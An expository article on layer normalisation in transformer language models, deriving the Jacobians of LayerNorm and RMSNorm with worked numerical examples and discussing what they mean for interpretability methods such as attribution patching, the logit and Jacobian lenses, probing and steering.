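# Layer Normalisation and the Limits of Jacobian Analysis in Transformer Language Models

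## Hidden states, normalisation layers and Jacobians

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token position, called the hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates in a large model. To study how a model reaches an answer, researchers often treat hidden states as points in a space and ask how the output would change if one of the points moved slightly. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this change. Standard software computes it easily, but interpreting it takes more care, largely because the model rescales its hidden states each time a component takes them as input.

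### One token through the model

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is", and follow the last token, "is". The model first looks up a stored vector for that token, which becomes the hidden state at the bottom of the network. A stack of transformer blocks then revises it. Each block contains an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position alone. In most current language models a block turns a hidden state h into a new hidden state h″ in two steps:

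h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm stands for a normalisation layer, and the two normalisation layers in a block have separate learned parameters. Attention also takes the normalised hidden states of earlier positions as input, but the formula omits them.

Several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at "is" and a key vector at every position up to and including "is", then takes the dot product of the query with each key. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. If "France" has most of the weight, most of the head's output at "is" comes from "France". In the MLP, one matrix expands the input to a larger number of coordinates, a nonlinear function acts on each of them, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size.

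Neither component overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so each position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The hidden state after any block equals the token's first vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP components up to that point. A model with 32 blocks therefore ends with a sum of 65 vectors at each position. A final normalisation layer rescales the sum, and the unembedding matrix U turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token:

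logits = U · Norm(h_final)

The additive form attracts analysts because U is linear, so without the final normalisation each of the 65 vectors would contribute separately to the logit for "Paris". Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their block equations, arguing that for a fixed input it is close to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with a single scaling factor, which only reweights the contributions. The input must be fixed because the factor depends on the hidden state, so anything that changes the hidden state also changes the factor.

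### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisation layers are common. For a hidden state h with d coordinates and mean μ, they compute

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √( (1/d) Σ (hᵢ − μ)² )

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/r, where r = √( (1/d) Σ hᵢ² )

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors. The denominator, σ or r, is the normalisation scale. Implementations usually add a tiny constant ε under the root to prevent division by zero. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026), a paper on ranking models for recommender systems, includes ε in its RMSNorm formula.

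Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to speed up training without computing statistics over a batch of examples, as the earlier batch normalisation method had required. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction of the mean to save computation, and measured running times 7 to 64 per cent shorter at comparable quality. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice for language models, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use it.

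The vector h = (9, 3, 3, 1) has mean 4, standard deviation 3 and root mean square 5. With γ at one and β at zero, LayerNorm gives (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) and RMSNorm gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Both outputs have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. Doubling h to (18, 6, 6, 2) leaves both outputs unchanged, an invariance that Ba and colleagues proved for LayerNorm and Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm (with ε in the formula, it holds only approximately). Every input coordinate affects every output coordinate through the normalisation scale. For example, doubling only the first coordinate of h raises the root mean square to about 9.26, which lowers the second coordinate of the RMSNorm output from 0.6 to 0.32, although the second coordinate of the input is still 3.

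The gain also differs from layer to layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 pre-trained language models from nine families and found that the gains in front of the MLPs vary strongly and systematically with depth in most of them, with Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma among the exceptions. Two components that read the same residual stream may therefore weight its coordinates quite differently.

### Normalising before or after the addition

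The block described above normalises the input of each component before the component reads it. This arrangement is pre-norm. The original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) normalised after the addition instead, an arrangement called post-norm:

h′ = Norm(h + Attention(h))

h″ = Norm(h′ + MLP(h′))

A pre-norm model normalises only the copy of the hidden state that each component takes as input, so the residual stream remains a plain sum until the final normalisation. A post-norm model normalises the residual stream itself twice per block, each time rescaling what earlier components added to it.

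Pre-norm became the usual choice because it trains more easily. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified transformer that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very low and rise gradually. In their German-to-English translation test, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser scored 8.45 on the BLEU scale of translation quality without this warm-up and around 34 with it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared hundreds of training configurations at sizes from 4 to 134 million parameters and also found post-norm harder to tune, though it cites a 2019 study in which post-norm did better on machine translation with plentiful data.

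Papers don't always use these labels in the same way. *SiameseNorm* (2026) counts Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of a component, as a kind of pre-norm, while *LayerRoPE* treats peri-norm as a separate placement. Anyone planning to differentiate a model should therefore check in its code where the normalisation layers are.

In a pre-norm transformer, nothing rescales the residual stream between blocks, so its magnitude tends to grow with depth, as *The Unseen Bias* (2025) explains. A perturbation of fixed size is therefore smaller relative to the hidden state in a late layer than in an early one.

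### The Jacobian and the first-order approximation

Let f be a function that takes a vector x and returns a vector. Its Jacobian J at x is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output coordinate i with respect to input coordinate j. For a small change δ in the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

This is the first-order approximation. With one variable, J is the ordinary derivative. For example, f(x) = x² has value 9 and derivative 6 at x = 3. For δ = 0.1, the approximation gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For δ = 1, it gives 15, and the true value is 16. For δ = −3, which takes the input to zero, it gives −9, and the true value is 0. The error here is exactly δ², so the approximation is accurate only for small steps.

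In a language model, x is usually the hidden state at some layer and position, and f is the computation from there to a chosen output. Because attention carries information forward, a change at one position can affect every later position too. Each pair of positions therefore has its own Jacobian, with nearly 17 million entries if the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. Analysts often choose a single number as the output, such as the logit for "Paris", which reduces the Jacobian to one row, the gradient.

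By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of blocks is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. Each step of a pre-norm block has the Jacobian I + C, where the identity matrix I comes from the residual addition and C comes from the component and the normalisation layer in front of it. *SiameseNorm* attributes the stable training of pre-norm models to the identity term, which gives every layer a direct path to the output. In a post-norm model, the Jacobian of the normalisation layer multiplies the whole sum at each step, including the identity term. The size of this normalisation Jacobian depends on the hidden state, and over many layers the product can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

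### Four methods that use hidden states

Gradient times input is an attribution method, which assigns parts of an output to parts of an input. It multiplies each input coordinate by the derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate and treats the product as the coordinate's contribution. For a linear function without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the output.

In activation patching, the analyst runs the model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", replaces one internal activation with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The activation's effect is the resulting change in some measure of the output, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Some researchers substitute zero or an average activation instead.

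Attribution patching estimates the same effect without the new run. It multiplies the gradient of the output measure by the difference between the original activation and its replacement, which gives a first-order approximation of the effect of that change. This is faster than direct patching. For the version that scores connections between components, Barez and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together, whereas direct patching needs a forward pass for each one. They warn that the estimate may miss nonlinear effects and interactions.

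The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one, applying the final normalisation layer and the unembedding to it and listing the tokens with the highest scores. This requires no derivatives, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that it assumes hidden states use the same coordinates in all layers. The Jacobian lens, introduced in that paper, tries to correct for this with a Jacobian averaged over many texts. Published formulas for the logit lens differ on whether to include normalisation. Barez and colleagues omit it and write the lens as the unembedding times the hidden state. Under RMSNorm, omitting the division changes the probabilities but not the ranking of tokens, while omitting the gain can change the ranking as well.

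### Predicting a change and dividing up an output

Analysts use the Jacobian both to predict the effect of a small change, as in attribution patching, and to work out how much of an existing output each coordinate, token or component supplied, as in gradient times input. A method can do one of these well and fail at the other.

The function x² shows how holding part of a function fixed can change its derivative. Let the input be 3, the sum of two parts, 2 and 1, much as a hidden state is the sum of the outputs of several components. The exact derivative at 3 is 6. If we write x² as x times x, hold one factor fixed at 3, and differentiate only the other, we get a frozen derivative of 3.

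| | Exact derivative (6) | Frozen derivative (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for x = 3.1 (true value 9.61) | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Shares of the parts 2 and 1 (output 9) | 12 and 6 | 6 and 3 |
| Predicted drop on removing the part 1 (true drop 5) | 6 | 3 |

The exact derivative predicts the small change almost perfectly, but its shares add up to 18, twice the output. The frozen derivative's shares add up to 9, the correct total, but it predicts only half of the small change. Both derivatives give the wrong effect for removing a whole part, which is what activation patching measures, one too high and the other too low. A correct total also doesn't prove that the shares are right, because removing the part with value 1 and then the part with value 2 lowers the output by 5 and then by 4, which also adds up to 9.

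The choice between an exact and a frozen Jacobian also arises in language models, on a larger scale. An exact Jacobian differentiates every dependence, including that of the normalisation scale on the hidden state, while a frozen Jacobian holds chosen quantities at their values on the given input. Circuit Tracer, a method that Barez and colleagues describe for drawing graphs of influence between a model's internal features, uses a frozen Jacobian. It fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales and blocks gradients through intermediate MLP outputs, so that each edge measures only direct influence. The edges break down a computation that has already taken place, and were not designed to predict what happens when a feature changes and the attention weights and scales change with it.

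Normalisation makes the two jobs diverge sharply because a normalisation layer's output does not depend on the length of its input. Its exact derivative is therefore zero, or nearly zero, in the radial direction, the direction in which the hidden state itself points. Other features of transformers also contribute to the divergence. Attention weights depend on the hidden states they average. Many current models, including Llama 3, use gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same input. Some hidden states also contain massive activations, single coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) connects these activations with the unbounded growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models.

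## Which vector-space operations mean something on hidden states

Hidden states are lists of numbers, so an analyst can always add two of them, double one, or measure the angle between a state at layer 10 and a state at layer 20. The result may not correspond to anything in the model, so each operation has to be checked separately. In a causal check, the analyst puts the resulting vector into the model and sees whether the output changes as expected. In a second check, the analyst rewrites the model's weights in a way that leaves every output the same and sees whether the measured quantity changes. If it does, the quantity is a property of one particular set of weights and not of the function they compute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) bases its critique of current practice on this second check.

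### Addition

Addition is the operation closest to what a transformer does, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so that moving a state along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding concept.

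Evidence that some vector-space operations are meaningful on hidden states comes from probing and steering. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates with a threshold. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in which such a probe separated true statements from false ones across many topics and datasets. In steering, the analyst adds a fixed vector to the hidden states during a run and checks whether the output changes. In one test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it would have answered "Soccer". They removed the hidden states' component along a vector associated with that word and added an equal amount of the vector for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such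 swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

A steering vector can come from a different model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B and rotated it into the coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. They gave the second model two dog photos side by side and added the vector only to the left half. The model then identified an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 such pairs of objects and four source models, it identified the new object only in the steered half in 92 per cent of tests.

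Probing and steering support different claims, however. A probe may pick up information that no later layer uses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalised the hypothesis separately for output words and input contexts, and proved that the output version corresponds to probing and the input version to steering. Even a single vector can support two claims. Yao and colleagues cite a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between two average activations. In one experiment they added this vector at its full length, and in another they removed each state's component along it, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, but the first is evidence about a displacement of a certain size and the second about a line.

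Layer normalisation also makes the effect of each contribution on the next component depend on the others, because all contributions share one normalisation scale.

### Scaling

Doubling a hidden state doesn't affect a component that reads it through a normalisation layer, but it does change the effect of adding another vector to the state. If a state has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns it by 26.6 degrees. If the state has length 100, the same vector turns it by only 2.9 degrees. Under RMSNorm, the added vector affects later components only through this change in direction.

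Zhang and colleagues focus on the ratio between the length of each update, after removing the part that points along the hidden state, and the length of the hidden state itself. They connect this ratio with a known weakness of pre-norm models, in which later layers contribute progressively less. Their alternative holds every hidden state at a constant length and converts the ratio directly into an angle of rotation. It reached a lower loss than pre-norm in their tests on small GPT-style models with 24 and 36 layers, which suggests that a network doesn't need the length of its hidden states to vary, at least at that size.

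A steering coefficient therefore has no fixed meaning. Yao and colleagues compare two standard methods. Contrastive Activation Addition equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although hidden states grow with depth. Activation Addition does not rescale its vectors, so their lengths depend on the sampled activations. A coefficient of 5 thus adds a vector of a different length in each method and at each layer. Murphy and Brostow avoid most of this problem by setting the length of the added vector to the median length of the hidden states at that layer.

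### Inner products and distances

Cosine similarity, projection and distance all require an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. Analysts nearly always use the ordinary dot product of the raw coordinates. It isn't obvious that anything in the model makes this the right choice.

In a model with no final normalisation, the logit of a token is the dot product u · h of its unembedding vector u with the last hidden state h. If we replace every h with Ah and every u with A⁻ᵀu, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose, all the logits stay the same. For example, the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) with the unembedding vector (2, 1) give logits of 3 and 1. If A triples the first coordinate, the states become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the unembedding vector becomes (2/3, 1). The logits are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the two states has gone from 0 to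 0.8. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, in which we can also subtract the same vector from all the unembeddings without changing the output probabilities.

Yao and colleagues stress that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, and the example shows why. A steering vector transforms by A, like a hidden state, while a probe transforms by A⁻ᵀ, like an unembedding vector. If both start as (1, 1), tripling the first coordinate of hidden states turns the steering vector into (3, 1) and the probe into (1/3, 1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6.

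Park and colleagues responded by choosing the inner product according to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely without the other. For example, a word's language can change while its grammatical number stays the same. The poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs* defines the causal inner product as one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. This inner product puts the vector for measuring a concept and the vector for steering it in the same space, so they can be meaningfully compared. A common way to get such an inner product is to whiten the unembedding vectors, that is, to transform them so that they vary equally in every direction.

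Critics doubt that the resulting right angles reveal much about concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Yao and colleagues relay the likely reason, which is that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can make them more so. A right angle under the causal inner product is therefore weak evidence about concepts unless unrelated or random directions fail to produce one.

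Murphy and Brostow show that once every component reads the residual stream through RMSNorm, with the learned gain moved into the matrix that follows, most changes of coordinates no longer preserve the model's function. For example, tripling the first coordinate sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (1, 1) to (3, 1), which reduces the ratio of the second state's length to the first's from 1.41 to 1.05. Division by length then rescales the two states in a different ratio than before, and no later linear map can correct this for all states. The only changes that still preserve the function are rotations, reflections and a uniform rescaling of the whole space. (LayerNorm permits one further change, along the direction it removes.) Angles in the residual stream of a normalised model are therefore a property of its function, but absolute lengths are not, because uniform rescaling changes them without changing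 the function.

This protection doesn't extend to the queries and keys inside an attention head. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves their dot products unchanged. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. They dispute that the cosines explain why the method works, but not that it works in practice. Their audit of common measurements includes the following cases.

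| Quantity | Changes of coordinates that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Span of a set of centred hidden states | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift |
| Cosine between two directions | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shift |
| Distance between states, size of a steering vector | Rotation and shift only |

Even a well-defined angle between two hidden states may depend on only a few of their coordinates. Suppose two states with 4,096 coordinates both have the value 50 in the same coordinate and values of ±0.5 in all the others. If the signs of the small coordinates are unrelated between the two states, the cosine is about 0.71, and nearly all of it comes from the one large coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in real models. Between one and five coordinates accounted for the variation in similarity, and in many cases removing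 one of them completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. These coordinates did not determine the models' behaviour and seemed to serve a few functions such as punctuation and position.

Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate before measuring similarity, by subtracting its mean over many texts and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising amounts to choosing a different inner product, so it needs the same justification as any other choice of inner product. Deleting the outliers can also lose information. When Murphy and Brostow removed the ten largest outlier directions before transferring steering vectors between models, the results got slightly worse. Massive activations are extreme outliers that occur at particular token positions.

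### Comparing layers

Hidden states in the residual stream have the same number of coordinates at every layer, and addition passes each coordinate into the same coordinate at the next layer. In this sense, all layers share the same axes. But the directions that carry a given piece of information change with depth, and so does the way later components use them. Researchers often estimate a direction at one layer and apply it unchanged at another simply because the dimensions match, a practice Yao and colleagues object to.

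The Jacobian lens corrects for this drift and the logit lens does not, so comparing their readings gives some idea of how large the drift is. According to the Jacobian lens paper, the two agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones. In the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens readings are mostly uninterpretable.

In a causal comparison, Murphy and Brostow moved steering vectors from one language model to another with a fitted linear map, then compared their side effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own Jacobian lens vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 for vectors from the Jacobian lens and 0.68 for vectors taken directly from the unembedding. At 20 to 33 per cent of the depth, it was 0.85 to 0.86 for the Jacobian lens and 0.44 to 0.48 for the unembedding. The test somewhat favours the Jacobian lens because the reference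 is also a Jacobian lens vector, but this applies at every depth, so it doesn't explain why the gap is much wider in early layers. Copying a direction unchanged is a reasonable approximation between neighbouring late layers but a poor one between an early layer and the output.

### More features than dimensions

A basis of a vector space is a set of vectors that combine to make each vector in the space in exactly one way. A model's concepts probably don't form a basis that would split each hidden state uniquely into amounts of "France", "capital city" and so on. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is too many for a basis. They do this by giving features directions that are not quite orthogonal and activating only a few at a time. A hidden state would then be a constant vector plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions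 from a much larger set.

When feature directions are linearly dependent, the same hidden state can be written as different combinations of features. For example, three unit vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so the state h = f₁ also equals 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. We cannot tell from h alone which description is right, but if we assume that few features are active, we choose the first. Sparse autoencoders, which learn large sets of feature directions from data, rely on the same assumption. Yao and colleagues note that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but generally does not eliminate it. The vectors also interfere with each other. The dot product of h with f₂ is −0.5, although the simpler description does not include f₂.

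In mathematics, a frame is a set of vectors that spans a space, possibly with more vectors than a basis needs. The Jacobian lens paper uses this term for the model's feature directions. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens provides one vector, the direction that on average most raises the model's tendency to produce that token. The paper treats these vectors as a subframe, a subset of the model's feature directions, and uses the term J-space for the states that can be built from a few of them.

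The J-space is the set of states that can be written as a combination of a limited number of lens vectors, typically 25, with no negative coefficients. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors together may span the entire space, and defining the J-space as their span would then exclude nothing. With these limits, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each possible choice of 25 tokens, rather than a subspace. The sum of two states that each use 25 tokens, with none in common, generally needs 50 and falls outside the J-space. Reversing the sign of a state usually takes it outside as well.

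This affects how one measures it. No matrix projects a state onto the J-space, so the researchers use a search procedure to find the nearest point. The answer depends on the limit, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and on the inner product that defines "nearest". By their measure the J-space holds at most 10 per cent of the variance of hidden states, yet it has a large causal role. They split vectors for individual concepts into a J-space part, with a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. In the experiment on naming a sport or other item, swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent for the remainders at equal strength. Explained variance would have been a poor guide to which part affected the answer. (Murphy and Brostow also write of a J-space, but mean the geometry of the lens vectors themselves.)

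### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used 49 combinations of weekday and interval, and 144 of month and interval. They looked at the hidden states of the weekday or month token along the two directions of greatest variation. At many layers, the days and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 also had these circles but got only trivial accuracy on the tasks, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

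A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so this finding is compatible with much of the vector-space view. But it raises the question of what points between the days represent. The average of the Monday and Tuesday vectors is also a vector, and it could represent late Monday or uncertainty between the two days.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested these readings on Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average weekday states and moved the weekday token's layer-2 state around it in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, and the size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 had seven minima, one at each day. The pattern remained, in weaker form, when they removed all weekday words from the output scores, which suggests that the existence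 of seven weekday tokens does not fully explain it.

In prompts that gave a clock time and a day, 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours was outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the time moved a state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, but steering the same distance along the part of the early-to-late difference that lay outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not produce states in the gaps between weekdays either, and in nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text the weekday states formed seven clusters with little between them.

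The case against a continuous ring in early layers is therefore fairly strong for these models, but it doesn't necessarily extend to every layer or every curved feature. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect, as in an earlier study that steered there. Weekdays are also discrete.

Character counts take many closely spaced values and seem to form a true curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a few dimensions, and groups of sparse features each respond to a section of the curve. Attention heads twist the curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the text. A later step arranges the estimates at right angles, so that a flat boundary can separate "break here" from "continue".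 Interventions confirmed this account, and the paper also identifies character sequences that disrupt the count. On a curve of this kind, the straight line between the points for 20 and 40 characters need not pass through the point for 30. The final decision is still linear, so the curved and linear descriptions apply at different stages of the computation.

### Normalisation as projection onto a sphere

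Normalisation places hidden states on a curved surface. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm, without its gain and bias, into two steps. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane whose coordinates sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation places it on a sphere with radius √d. The vector (9, 3, 3, 1) from the previous section becomes (5, −1, −1, −3), which has length 6, and dividing by the standard deviation, 3, reduces the length to 2. Only the first step is linear, and RMSNorm omits it.

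Centring and scaling can both help attention. A query that points along (1, 1, …, 1) has a dot product of zero with every centred vector, so the head attends equally to all positions. In a toy task of finding the most frequent token, a model without centring needed three times as many training steps. Scaling places the vectors on a sphere, where none lies inside the region enclosed by the others. No query can give the highest score to a vector that does lie inside such a region. In a four-layer language model with only eight dimensions, 32 to 51 per cent of the vectors at each layer were unselectable in this way without scaling, and none were with it. Brody and colleagues say that these effects matter mainly in small models, since high-dimensional vectors rarely enclose one another.

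The nonlinearity of the second step has wider consequences. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, show that it can solve XOR, the standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. Their construction uses only linear maps (including shifts) and division by length:

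1. Rotate the plane by 45 degrees. The first class moves to (0, 0) and (0, 1.41), the second to (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71).
2. Set the second coordinate of every point to 0.5. The first class merges into (0, 0.5), and the second becomes (−0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5).
3. Divide each point by its length. The first class becomes (0, 1), the second (−0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, 0.58).
4. Read off the second coordinate, which is 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second.

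Steps 2 and 3 fold the line, giving two points on opposite sides of zero the same second coordinate, much as an absolute value would. A model could use this fold to separate extreme values from ordinary ones. At the fold, the derivative of the second coordinate is zero, although a step of 0.71 in either direction changes the class. Stretching the first coordinate before dividing by the length instead moves most of its values close to 1 or −1, so the result is roughly the sign of the original coordinate. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and then dividing by the length gives a first coordinate of 0.97, while (−0.6, 0.8) gives −0.97.

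Ni and colleagues repeat such steps to prove that a network of linear maps and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer, can fit any labelling of m samples if its depth grows in proportion to m. They also trained networks of this kind, 256 neurons wide, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A linear classifier reached 18.5 per cent accuracy on the training images, and the networks with LayerNorm reached 55.9 per cent. The gain was much smaller on MNIST's handwritten digits, from 15.4 to 19.4 per cent. Networks with batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm did not beat the linear classifier on either dataset.

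These results show what normalisation can do, but not whether language models use it this way. The proof needs a depth proportional to the number of samples, and attention and MLPs give transformers nonlinearity more directly. Still, an analyst can't assume that a stretch of the model is linear just because it contains no MLP.

### The case for the linear approximation

Defenders of linear methods accept most of this. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) concedes that some representations are not perfectly linear but argues that many high-level concepts are close enough to linear for probing and steering to work. The steering results above support this, since in real networks with normalisation at every block, adding one vector can change the reported sport or the animal in half of an image.

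One reason to expect this is that components add their outputs, and a modest addition changes the normalisation scale only slightly. Linear structure may also be shared across trained networks. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation between two language models carried over 92 per cent of the steering effect achieved by the best unrestricted linear map. Because this figure compares two linear maps, it doesn't measure how linear the models are.

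The weekday experiments suggest how steering can succeed without a linear path. Swapping Monday for Tuesday moves the hidden state from one cluster to another, and the model produces states in both clusters on ordinary text. The swap can work even if the states between the clusters have no meaning. A successful swap is good evidence about the two endpoints, but we learn little from it about the Jacobian at either one, because the Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes.

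## Working out the derivative of a normalisation layer

A normalisation layer is one of the few parts of a transformer whose Jacobian can be written in one line. The Jacobian is a scalar times a projection. The scalar rescales every small change to the input, and the projection removes changes in the radial direction.

### The RMSNorm Jacobian

With the gain at one and ε at zero, RMSNorm divides a vector x by its normalisation scale r = ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Output coordinate i is yᵢ = xᵢ/r. A small change in input coordinate j affects it in two ways:

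1. If i and j are the same coordinate, the numerator changes, which contributes 1/r to the derivative.
2. The normalisation scale changes too. Its derivative with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/(d r), so the quotient rule contributes −xᵢxⱼ/(d r³).

As a matrix, this is

J = (1/r) I − x xᵀ/(d r³)

Replacing r with ‖x‖/√d and writing x̂ for x/‖x‖, the unit vector in the radial direction, gives

J = (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

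*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) and *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) both use this form. The projection I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes the part of any change δ that points along x, and the factor √d/‖x‖, which is 1/r, rescales the perpendicular part that remains. So Jx = 0, as expected of a layer whose output doesn't depend on the length of x.

For x = (3, 4), which has length 5, the output is (0.849, 1.131). The factor √2/5 is 0.283, and the rows of the projection are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying the first row by x gives 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0, and the second row also gives zero.

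Now let δ = (0, 4), which doubles the second coordinate of the input. The linear prediction is (0.305, 1.539), but the true output is (0.497, 1.324). Both predicted changes have the right sign but are too large. The first coordinate falls by 0.352 instead of the predicted 0.543, and the second rises by 0.193 instead of 0.407.

### Reading the zero correctly

For the second output coordinate, gradient times input assigns −0.407 to the first input coordinate and 0.407 to the second. These attributions sum to zero, even though the output is 1.131.

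Both numbers are correct as derivatives. Raising the first input coordinate by 1 per cent lowers the second output by 0.0041, as −0.407 implies. But it is a mistake to treat the two numbers as shares of the 1.131.

The same thing happens at the top of a language model. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the final hidden state, and *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves that the gradient of the training loss is therefore perpendicular to that state when ε is zero. The same argument applies to a single logit, so gradient times input on the final hidden state sums to zero for every prompt, even though the prediction is computed from that state.

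The zero derivative along x also fails to predict the effect of deleting x. Setting δ = −x removes the whole vector, yet the linear approximation predicts no change in the output. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the true output stays almost constant as the length of x shrinks from 5 to a few hundredths, but then it drops to zero. The derivative is correct, but using a local rate of change to divide up an output or predict the effect of a deletion gives distorted results.

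### LayerNorm, the gain and ε

In LayerNorm, the same division acts on the centred vector x_c, and the centring step has the Jacobian I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 stands for the all-ones vector. By the chain rule,

J = (√d/‖x_c‖)(I − x̂_c x̂_cᵀ)(I − (1/d)11ᵀ)

For the earlier vector x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the centred vector x_c is (5, −1, −1, −3) and the factor in front is 1/3. The Jacobian sends both (1, 1, 1, 1) and x_c to zero. It also sends x to zero, because x = x_c + 4(1, 1, 1, 1).

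LayerNorm thus removes two of the d directions, leaving 4,094 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. In two dimensions it leaves none, so it turns (3, 4), and every other pair whose second number is larger, into (−1, 1). The example above used RMSNorm for this reason.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the RMSNorm Jacobian with the gain and ε included:

J = (1/r) D − D x xᵀ/(d r³), where r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

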